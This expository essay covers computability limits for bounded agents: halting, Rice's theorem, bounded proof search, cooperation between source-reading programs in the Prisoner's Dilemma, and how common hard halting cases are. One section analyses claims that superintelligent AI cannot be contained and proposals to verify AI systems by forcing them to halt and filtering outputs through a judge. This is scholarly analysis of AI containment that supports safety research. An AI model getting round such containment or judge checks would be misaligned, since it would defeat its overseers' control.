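# How bounded agents reason about themselves and each other when some questions are undecidable

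## Programs, proofs and games: the basic ideas

In decision theory and game theory, a bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited time and memory. When the agent and those it deals with are all computer programs, much of the information that would help it choose well is about what a program will do, such as which action the opponent will take or where the agent's own reasoning will end up. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no single method answers every question of this kind, and that no consistent set of axioms for arithmetic settles every arithmetical statement. A bounded agent still has to act, and research on how it might do so draws on a fairly small set of ideas from computability, logic and game theory.

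### Programs that halt and programs that do not

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out one step at a time. The standard mathematical model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has finitely many internal states and a tape of squares, each with room for one symbol. Its program is a finite table of rules of the form "in this state, on reading this symbol, write that symbol, move one square left or right, and go into that state." The model allows unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this makes negative results very strong, because when no Turing machine can compute something, the reason is never a lack of memory or time. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can solve any problem that some mechanical method can solve. If they are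 right, no program in any language can solve a problem that Turing machines can't.

A program halts if it stops after finitely many steps with an output. A program that starts with a positive number and keeps adding 1 as long as the result is positive clearly never halts. Other cases are harder. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

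No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. This result is called the halting theorem. To prove it, suppose there were such a tester, H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. We can use H to write a program D that takes a text p and runs H with p as both the program and the input. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops if H says it halts and halts if H says it loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such tester can exist.

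Wikipedia's *Halting problem* credits the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper and the name to the logician Martin Davis. Turing's machines had no halting state, because he meant them to compute the digits of real numbers, which go on forever. Emil Post added one. The problem Turing proved undecidable was whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol.

A set of yes-or-no questions is an undecidable problem if no single algorithm answers every question in the set correctly. The best-known example is whether a program halts. By Rice's theorem, every nontrivial semantic property of programs is also undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs, or fails to output, for each input, and nontrivial if some programs have it and some lack it. For example, whether a program outputs "cooperate" when it receives a certain text is a semantic property. Rice's theorem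 doesn't cover whether a program finishes within ten steps, because that isn't a semantic property, and *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives a short tester for it that runs the program for ten steps and checks whether it has finished.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check whether a text is a correct proof. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the step from one number to the next. They also include induction, by which a statement holds for every number if it holds for 0 and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that recognising one is a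 routine mechanical task.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove false statements.

The statements of PA are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to make them describe texts too. Once every text has a number, a claim about texts becomes a claim about their numbers. "Program p, on input x, outputs C" is then an arithmetical statement. If p does output C on x, PA proves it, because one can turn the record of the finite run into a proof. This holds whatever programming language p is written in.

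Proofs are texts too, so arithmetic can also describe proofs, and here the notation has to keep two levels apart:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⊢ p | there is a proof of p (a remark about the system, from outside) |
| ⊢ₖ p | there is a proof of p of at most k symbols (likewise from outside) |
| □p | the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of p" |
| □ₖp | the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of p of at most k symbols" |

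Sentences with a box can occur inside proofs, including proofs about programs that look for proofs. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, not the number of lines, because a three-line proof is hardly short if one of the lines would not fit on any physical computer (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*).

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted. His second is that such a system does not prove its own consistency. So PA does not prove the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), "there is no proof that 0 equals 1". The limit applies only to proofs within the system. Mathematicians may have good arguments that a system is consistent, and a stronger system can often prove it.

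The second theorem limits what PA can prove about even the simplest programs. DefectBot is a program that ignores its input and always outputs D, for "defect". PA proves that DefectBot outputs D, but it does not prove the sentence "there is no proof in PA that DefectBot outputs C", where C stands for "cooperate". An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that even one statement has no proof in PA would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the distinction between proving that DefectBot defects and proving that PA has no proof that it cooperates essential. The paper uses a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA with the consistency of PA as an extra axiom. PA+1 does prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

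The difficulty changes when proofs are limited to k symbols. For any particular k, PA can prove that no proof of that length shows that DefectBot cooperates, because there are only finitely many texts to check. But a proof that checks them all may be much longer than k symbols. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, warn against confusing three things: that p has no proof within k symbols, that "not p" has one, and that the system proves that p has no short proof. In a sound system, a short disproof of p rules out a short proof of p, but the absence of a short proof doesn't imply that a short disproof exists. An agent that has searched every text up to length k and found no proof of p has therefore not refuted p, and it may be unable to prove within the same k symbols that its search found none.

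*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for an agent that searches for proofs by brute force. One routine generates every text of up to k characters, one at a time, and a second, the proof checker, tests whether each text is a valid proof of the statement in question. The search returns True as soon as a text passes, or False if none does. The number k is the agent's proof budget. It ensures that the search always halts, and the answer depends only on whether a proof of at most k characters exists.

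The search is also far too slow to run in practice, but it defines what a reasoner with budget k can establish. It tries strings of Python's 100 printable characters, so a budget of 10 already means about 10²⁰ texts, and ten characters are too few even for a proof that DefectBot defects. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, should be enough for that proof in any reasonable proof language. They expect their results to carry over to provers that search more cleverly.

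### How a program can refer to its own text

An agent that reasons about an opponent's response to it needs its own source code as data. It cannot just contain a quotation of itself, since the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program of which it is only a part. The usual solution goes by the name of quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Start with a template that has a gap in it:

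*Let s be [gap]. Put a quotation of s into the gap in s, and call the result "me". Then do the following with "me" …*

To finish the program, we fill the gap in the template with a quotation of the template itself. When the program runs, s is the template, and putting a quotation of the template into its own gap produces the full text of the running program. From then on, "me" stands for that text, and the remaining instructions can compare it with another text or look for proofs about it.

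Kleene's recursion theorem establishes that this works for computable functions generally. The counterpart in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) there is a sentence ψ such that

⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the number that encodes ψ. The sentence ψ is provably equivalent to the claim that ψ itself has the property F, and the proof uses the same trick of substituting a formula into itself. Someone who designs a game between programs can also spare the players the trouble. In the code of Critch and colleagues every agent simply comes with a copy of its own source.

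### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

A game, in the technical sense, specifies the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player would gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Critch uses, player 1's first in each cell, the game is:

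| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets one unit more, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the other player gets two units less. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off with mutual cooperation.

In the games of Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players choose programs instead of actions. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing C or D, and these actions determine the payoffs as before. This is a program game. The rules also have to provide for programs that never halt, which Tennenholtz did by using a language without loops. A program equilibrium is a Nash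 equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Two copies of DefectBot form a program equilibrium, since no player can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects. Reading the opponent's code doesn't remove this bad outcome, but it makes a better one possible. Tennenholtz's first example shows how, using a one-line program: if the other player's program is the same text as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot, and Critch calls it IsMeBot. Tennenholtz was not the first to think of it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also credits McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

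If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither player can gain by switching, and the two copies are in equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Players can thus sustain cooperation in a game they play only once, with no reputation at stake and no court to enforce a promise.

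Tennenholtz went on to show that the same idea works in any game. A combination of possibly randomised actions is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. Everyone submits the same program, which plays the agreed actions if all the submitted texts match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one.

The weakness is that cooperation depends on the programs' exact text. If one of two CliqueBots contains an extra comment, which doesn't change what the program does, each defects against the other and both players' payoffs drop from 2 to 1. Either player would have done better by submitting an exact copy of the other's program, but in a one-shot game they learn this too late, so they must have agreed on every character beforehand. The same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python.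 Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for refusing to cooperate with agents that function identically. A list of acceptable texts would help a little, though Barasz and colleagues object that someone then has to work out in advance, outside the program, which agents belong on it.

A player wants to know how its opponent will behave, specifically whether it will cooperate. Comparing two programs' texts is easy and always finishes, but by Rice's theorem no tester can correctly decide for every program whether that program cooperates when given a particular text. Running the opponent to see what it does is not enough either. If the opponent does the same, each program starts a simulation of the other, which contains a simulation of the first, and so on without end, so neither program ever chooses an action.

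## What an undecidability theorem rules out

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts or what it outputs. Since agents are programs, this seems to imply that nobody can predict what an agent will do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for instance, argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

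Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. DefectBot is a program, and anyone who reads its code can predict that it will defect. The mistake is to infer "no method works for this program" from "no method works for all programs". *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* describes a common version of this mistake, the belief that one can never tell whether a program will halt without running it.

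### The order of the quantifiers

The halting theorem has this form:

*For every tester T there is a program p on which T fails.*

The pessimistic argument needs a much stronger statement, and it also needs p to be the agent in question:

*There is a program p on which every tester T fails.*

In the halting theorem, the program p on which a tester T fails may depend on T, and in the proof it does. The program D contains the tester H and does the opposite of whatever H predicts D will do. Another tester may be right about D, but it will fail on a different program built from that tester in the same way.

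No single question defeats every tester, so the stronger statement is false. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) shows this for testers that sometimes fail to answer but never answer wrongly. A question is hard for a tester if the tester fails to answer it. By the halting theorem, any such tester T₁ has a hard question I₁. Let T₂ be a copy of T₁ with the correct answer to I₁ built in, which is "yes" if the program in I₁ halts and "no" if it doesn't. The halting theorem applies to T₂ as well, so T₂ has a different hard question I₂, and we can repeat the repair forever. Every tester therefore has infinitely many hard questions, but no question is hard for every tester.

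### Single programs and finite sets

The repair works because any single halting question is trivially decidable. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture either halts or runs forever. A tester that ignores its input and always outputs "yes" is correct if the program halts, and one that always outputs "no" is correct if it doesn't. So an algorithm that answers the question correctly exists, even though nobody knows which of the two it is.

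Only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable, because for any finite set, some finite table lists the right answers. Valmari uses this to show that any tester can be modified to be right about every program up to a chosen size, though he notes that we may not know which table to use.

Sometimes people do work out which machines in a finite set halt. The fifth busy beaver number is the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with five working states and two symbols can take before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. Establishing it requires showing that every such machine that runs for longer never halts, and Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* (2024) points out that this means solving the halting problem for each machine. Researchers settled the machines case by case, without a general halting tester, and established that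 the number is 47,176,870.

### Right answers that a theory cannot justify

A defender of the pessimistic argument can reasonably reply that the mere existence of a correct table doesn't help an agent. The agent needs a reason to trust one table over another, and if that reason must be a proof in some fixed theory, then there are particular programs for which no such proof exists.

For any sound theory that can describe programs and whose proofs a machine can check, there is at least one program that never halts although the theory cannot prove it. Otherwise, we could build a halting tester that runs a program and, in parallel, searches for a proof that the program never halts. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof, so the tester would always answer correctly, but no such tester exists.

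For example, Peano Arithmetic (PA) can't settle whether the following program halts. The program goes through all texts in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof in PA that 0 = 1, and halts at the first that is. PA proves only true statements, so no such proof exists and the program runs forever. PA therefore can't prove that the program halts. It can't prove that the program runs forever either. PA can prove that this is equivalent to there being no proof of 0 = 1, that is, to PA being consistent. A proof that the program runs forever would therefore give PA a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

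A statement that a theory neither proves nor refutes is independent of the theory. Logicians sometimes call such a statement "undecidable" too, but this is a property of one statement relative to one theory, not of a whole set of questions. The statement that the contradiction search never halts is independent of PA, yet we have just concluded that it is true by assuming that PA is sound. The stronger system PA+1 proves it in a few lines, but PA+1 cannot prove that a search for contradictions in PA+1 never halts.

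Whenever a program halts, PA can prove that it halts. So if PA can neither prove nor disprove that a program halts, the program runs forever.

Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009, later updated) describes an even more direct example. By quining, one can write a program M that lists the theorems of a consistent theory and stops if it finds the theorem "M never stops". If M stopped, the theory would prove both that M never stops and, from the record of the run, that M stops. A consistent theory cannot prove both, so M runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does.

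Explicit examples can be fairly small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed one with 7,910 states for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. They expected a machine that searched the consequences of ZFC for a contradiction to need far more states, so theirs looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that Harvey Friedman had connected to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. Stefan O'Rear later built much smaller machines that search for a contradiction directly. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on busy beaver research, reports a machine for PA with 372 states. Aaronson has conjectured that ten are enough, according to bbchallenge's *Logical independence*.

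So the reply is right that some programs are beyond any given theory. But the quantifiers come in the same order as before. For every sound theory there is a program whose running forever it cannot prove, and no program is beyond every sound theory, because one can always add the true statement about that program as an axiom. (An agent that doesn't know which statement is true can't make use of this.)

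To conclude that a particular agent is unpredictable, one would have to show that its behaviour depends on something like the contradiction search. One such agent runs the whole search and cooperates if it ends. It never cooperates, but PA cannot prove this. If the agent instead stops after a million steps and defects, PA can prove what it does, because the run is finite. The same is true of any agent with a deadline, and the remaining difficulty is the length of the proof.

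### Ways around the theorem

The halting theorem rules out a tester for whether programs halt that accepts every program, always answers "yes" or "no", and is always right. Dropping any one of these three requirements makes a useful tester possible.

A three-way tester, in Valmari's terminology, may answer "I don't know", but its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. One that always answers "I don't know" qualifies, though it is useless. A better one simulates the program up to a step limit. It answers "yes" if the program halts by then and "no" if the program returns exactly to an earlier configuration, since it will then loop forever. Otherwise it answers "I don't know".

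Turing's construction no longer yields a contradiction if a halting tester may answer "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". Suppose a program D asks the tester whether D halts, then loops if the answer is "yes" and halts if it is "no" or "I don't know". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so the tester answers "I don't know" and D halts. Someone who knows how the tester works can see that D halts, although the tester can't report it. How often a tester has to answer "I don't know" depends heavily on the programming language and on how one counts programs. An opponent may also choose a program because it is hard to test.

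Another option is to restrict the language so that every program in it halts. Tennenholtz's language without loops does this, and so would a language that fixes the number of iterations of each loop before the loop starts. We can then find out what a program does on a given input by running it.

A reasonably expressive language in which every program halts cannot contain its own interpreter, meaning a program U(p, x) that outputs whatever p outputs on x. If it did, it would also contain the program that takes p and outputs U(p, p) + 1. When run on its own text, that program would have to output one more than it outputs. Therefore, no player written in such a language can simulate every opponent written in it.

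Even when a program is guaranteed to halt, some questions about its behavior across all inputs remain undecidable. For any Turing machine M, we can write a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and outputs D if M has halted by then and C otherwise. This program halts on every input. It outputs C on every input if and only if M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this form whether it always cooperates.

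Real computers have finite memory, which makes halting decidable in principle. A closed deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so if it is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated one and will never stop. A tester needs room only for the m bits and a counter of about the same size, but running time is the main obstacle because one megabit already allows about 2^1,000,000 configurations. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) suggests designing systems for a limit more like 2⁸⁰.

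Finally, a designer can write an agent together with a proof of what it does. The designer can discard any program that is too hard to analyse, while a tester has to analyse whatever program it is given. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding one would have been infeasible. In a program game, a player who wants the opponent to be confident that the player's program will cooperate has a good reason to submit one that comes with a proof.

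### The dispute over containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies computability theory to a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. The paper proves that no procedure Harm(R, D) can determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly if T halts on I, so a procedure that was right about harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

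The proof is correct, and it shows that no procedure is right for all pairs of programs and inputs. It doesn't show that any particular system is beyond analysis. In the published version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues say much the same about the halting problem, that it leaves some programs predictable but not all. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, did not include that sentence and called containment impossible. The abstract of the published version uses the phrase "total containment" instead.

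Their argument is harder to dismiss because they also assume that a superintelligent program can simulate every Turing machine and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. With a universal program, varying the input alone can produce an undecidable set of questions. HaltHarm is a single fixed program, and no algorithm determines for every input whether it does harm. So it isn't enough to answer that there is only one program if that program has to face unlimited inputs.

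But some questions about a program are easy to answer even if it can simulate every machine. Suppose an agent simulates the machine its input describes and outputs D if the simulation ends. No algorithm can tell for every input whether this agent will output anything, but it never outputs C, because its code contains no instruction to do so. To reach their conclusion about a given superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues would need to show that its harmful actions depend on its computations the way HaltHarm's do.

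They also consider restricting attention to classes of programs that formal verification can handle, but reject this for superintelligence, arguing that such systems use Turing-complete languages, have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. This may well be a serious practical difficulty, but they assert it rather than prove it. A program written in a Turing-complete language can still be easy to verify, as DefectBot would be.

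Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result. They assume a judge, a computable function that takes a system's input and output and either approves or disapproves. No verifier can determine for every system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They instead propose building systems from components and operations with proven properties and requiring that the systems halt, an approach that Alfonseca and colleagues reject.

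The main example Melo and colleagues give is a neural network that performs a fixed amount of computation on inputs of L bits. One can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with the judge. It takes less computation to run the judge alongside the network and replace any output it rejects with a default that it approves. This guarantees approved outputs for any system that always halts, provided that the judge also halts and every input has an approved default. If the network runs inside a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting, the system may no longer be guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the system into a final state.

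This shows that useful classes of checkable systems exist, but some of their claims go too far. They write that making halting decidable also makes other nontrivial properties decidable. That is true of their network because its inputs have a fixed length, but it is false for inputs of unlimited length, as the program that runs M for n steps shows. They also suggest a utility function whose time penalty eventually outweighs any reward, and say that it guarantees halting. Unlike the counter, it does so only if the system acts to maximise that function, and whether a system does what its designers specified is the question they began with.

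Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned with human values. Their method leaves open how to write a judge that captures those values, and they point out that the same construction could produce a provably misaligned system.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He concedes that one can decide whether a property holds in any one finite structure, such as a particular hardware configuration, though this may take a prohibitive amount of computation. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every first-order sentence whether it is true in all finite structures. He argues that this matters because a system that modifies itself might end up in any configuration.

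This theorem is again about all sentences, but a designer needs a guarantee for one specification and for the configurations the system can reach. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. A simple case contradicts this. Let "safe" mean "halts on every input", and let the system begin as a program that outputs 0 on every input. At each step, the system replaces itself with a program that, on input y, runs the old version on 0 and on y. If the two results agree, the new program outputs that result plus 1. Otherwise it loops forever. This rule would turn some safe programs into unsafe ones, as his theorem requires. But from this starting program, the successive versions output 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever the input. The system never stops changing what it computes, and a short induction proves that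 every version halts on every input.

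## How common the hard cases are

Infinitely many questions are hard for a halting tester, but they can still be a tiny share of all questions. If so, an agent could usually ignore the halting theorem and accept an occasional "I don't know".

To say what share of programs are hard cases, we first need a population of programs. The usual approach is to take all programs of size n, find the share with some property, and see how that share changes as n grows. A set of programs is generic if its share tends to one as n grows. The hopeful conjecture is that some tester is right about every program in a generic set. Whether this is true depends on the programming language, the measure of size, and the input the programs get. Researchers have reached opposite answers from choices that all look reasonable.

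### Turing machines with random tables

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first published in 2006) proves the conjecture for one common kind of Turing machine. The machine has n working states and a separate halt state, and it reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape that has a left end and continues forever to the right. Its rule table has 2n entries, one for each pair of working state and symbol. Each entry gives one of n + 1 next states, one of two symbols to write and one of two directions to move, so there are 4(n + 1) possible values per entry and (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs of size n. The machine starts at the left end of the tape, which is full of 0s. If the head moves off the left end, the computation ends, and Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting.

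We can pick a program at random by filling in each entry at random when the machine first uses it. Suppose the machine has taken k steps without repeating a state. Its next state is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 states, and n − k of those are new. For a fixed k, the proportion of new states tends to one as n grows, so nearly all large programs get through their first k steps without repeating a state.

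While the machine keeps entering new states, it uses a new entry at each step, and half of the possible entries send the head left. The head therefore moves like a random walk, with each step decided by a coin toss. By a theorem of Pólya, such a walk on a one-way tape falls off the end with probability one. So we can choose k large enough that the walk almost certainly falls off within k steps, and then n large enough that nearly all programs of size n behave like the walk for that long.

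The tester simulates the program for n steps. It outputs "yes" if the program halts and "no" if the head falls off, and it stops without an answer if a state repeats first. One of these must happen within n steps because the program has only n working states. The tester is therefore fast, never wrong, and successful on a generic set.

Almost all of its answers are "no" because the head fell off the tape, typically before the program had done anything of interest. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) points out that half of all programs fall off at the first step, because their first instruction is to move left. Valmari calls such cases an "anomaly stealing the result", where a theorem holds for a reason that has little to do with the question. His example is a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists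 of spaces. This language can express everything C++ can, but nearly all its programs are trivial to test.

On a tape that is infinite in both directions, the head cannot fall off, and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory, since results about computability should not depend on such details. The two-way case was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen reviewed the subject in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015). A much weaker result holds for every kind of tape. A random entry avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so all 2n entries avoid it with probability (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%. Those programs never halt, so a tester can safely answer "no" for them.

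Even with a one-way tape, the hard programs become rare only slowly. After 100 steps, about 8% of random walks are still on the tape. A better tester could not make the hard programs become rare much faster, because Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) proved in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* that halting is undecidable on every strongly generic set. Gilman and colleagues call a set strongly generic if the share of programs outside it shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

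Valmari explains that results of this kind rest on padding a machine with states it never reaches, which doesn't change what the machine does. If a machine M has m states, only 2m of the larger machine's entries have to agree with M's, so at least one in (4(n + 1))²ᵐ programs of size n is a padded copy of M. As n grows, this share shrinks like a fixed power of 1/n. If the share of hard programs shrank faster than that, some copies of M would have to be easy, and we could find out whether M halts by running the tester on larger and larger copies in parallel until it answered for one. This would work for every M, which the halting theorem rules out.

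Other undecidable problems differ widely in how common their hard cases are, so we can infer very little about this from undecidability alone. In the Post correspondence problem, one is given a list of pairs of words and must decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text with its first words as with its second words. Gilman and colleagues give a tester that answers "no" if neither word in any pair is the beginning of the other, because no pair could then come first in a solution. The share of lists on which it fails shrinks exponentially. By contrast, Myasnikov and Rybalov showed that some problems are undecidable on every generic set. Their examples include certain word problems, where the task is to decide whether a fixed list of replacement rules can turn one text into another.

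### Languages that pack information tightly

A random table is usually an inefficient description of a meaningless program, so a language that is as concise as possible may be a fairer test. Bienvenu and colleagues study optimal machines, which are interpreters for programs written as strings of bits. An interpreter is optimal if switching to any other interpreter shortens the shortest program for an output by at most a constant number of bits.

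For these machines, the hopeful conjecture is false. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that tries to decide halting gives a wrong answer or no answer on more than some positive constant fraction of the strings of at most n bits, once n is large enough. The constant may depend on the algorithm, but there is also a single positive constant that every algorithm's failure rate reaches for infinitely many n. Randomizing the algorithm doesn't help.

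The proof is a counting argument. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs in parallel until H of them have halted, then print a text that none of them outputs. Any description of H must therefore take about n bits, because a much shorter one would let us write a program of fewer than n bits that prints this text, and no such program exists.

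Suppose an algorithm fails on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the strings. We run it on all of them until at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ have no answer, then count the "yes" answers. The count differs from H by at most a small multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, so about n − d bits are enough to correct it. If d were large, these bits and the few needed to state d would describe H in fewer than n bits. So d must stay below some constant, and the share of failures, roughly 2⁻ᵈ, cannot tend to zero.

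Bienvenu and colleagues also show that on an optimal machine, the share of programs that halt keeps fluctuating as program length grows, without approaching a limit, so no overall percentage exists.

Everyday languages are not optimal in this sense, because they use characters for things like quotation marks. Valmari still obtained a similar result for C++ programs paired with an input file. He left out programs with comments, because comments would otherwise dominate the count without changing what any program does. For every tester that may answer "I don't know" but never answers wrongly, the share of hard pairs stays above a positive constant at all large sizes. The same holds for halting and non-halting pairs separately.

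A share of hard cases that never vanishes may still be so small that nobody would ever come across one by chance. One of Valmari's proofs gives a single lower bound on the share that holds for all testers at infinitely many sizes. The bound is 1/(2 × 256ᴸ⁺¹), where L is the length in bytes of a particular program that the proof constructs. If that program takes 1,000 bytes, the bound is about 10⁻²⁴¹¹, though the true share may be far higher.

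Valmari's results also show that how often a tester must fail depends on what the program reads. Imagine a language whose compiler ignores any text after the end of the program. Nearly all long texts in this language are then short programs followed by junk. A tester that decides whether programs halt without input can store the right answers for enough short programs to make its failure rate as low as one likes, though never zero. But if each program reads its own text, the junk becomes part of the input, and copies of one program with different junk can behave differently. There is then a positive constant that every tester's failure rate reaches at infinitely many program lengths.

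The hard cases in that proof are all copies of a contrary program, which gets a prediction of what it will do and does the opposite. This is closer to a program game, where every player reads a text. The proof establishes that such programs make up a fixed share of all possible texts, but not how often anyone would write one.

### Programs that have already run for a long time

In practice, people often run a program for a while and conclude that it will never stop. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* suggests that this is usually right. They prove that, for any k, one can compute a time T such that an N-bit program still running at time T has a probability of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting.

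Calude and Stay define probability over two random choices, a program and a running time. All N-bit programs are equally likely, and the running time comes from a fixed, computable probability distribution. For any such distribution, one can compute a time T beyond which the total probability is below 2⁻ᵏ. The proof uses only this fact, not the number of programs that halt late, so the bound would hold even if most of them did.

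With Calude and Stay's example distribution, T only has to exceed k by a constant that depends on the machine. The cut-off is then the same for a ten-bit program and a million-bit one, which would be absurd as a claim about the share of programs that will still halt.

For optimal machines, the result of Bienvenu and colleagues rules out the stronger claim that the title seems to make. Suppose we could compute, for every length N and every k, a time after which fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the N-bit programs would still halt. A tester could then run each program for that long and answer "no" if it was still running. Its failure rate would be below 2⁻ᵏ at every length, and for large k that is below the constant that every algorithm's failure rate must reach at infinitely many lengths. So although such a time always exists, no algorithm can compute it.

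Calude and Stay defend their assumption by showing that, after a certain point, there are almost no times at which an N-bit program can stop. This is true but gives the assumption little support, because it would hold even if late halting were common. There are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so together they can stop at no more than 2ᴺ different times.

They acknowledge the practical limits. The probabilities depend on the choice of machine, and a machine that counts steps in an odd way can make a threshold meaningless. In one natural programming language, a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits. For a program of that length, the threshold in their result about stopping times would be more than 2^6,968 steps, and they call such a computation hopeless.

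### Every machine with five states

For very small programs, one can count cases instead of arguing about limits. The proof of the fifth busy beaver number, 47,176,870, covers every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports how many machines each method handled. The machines' tapes are infinite in both directions, so the head can't run off the end.

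There are about 16.7 trillion such tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in entries the machine never uses. The enumeration avoids these duplicates by starting with an empty table and running the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then creates a branch for each way of filling in that entry and repeats the process on each branch. If a machine runs forever without reaching another missing entry, the remaining gaps don't matter and the branch ends. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever.

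| Method | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Simulation with a check for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Automatic search for a closed set of configurations | 6,011,719 |
| Closed sets supplied in advance | 40 |
| Long simulation, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to another machine already decided | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

The check for loops detects machines that return to an earlier configuration or repeat the same pattern further along the tape. Together with plain simulation, it settled 96.7% of the machines. Another method settled nearly all the others by finding a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set can never halt. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes the method practical because a loose description is often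 much easier to check than an exact one.

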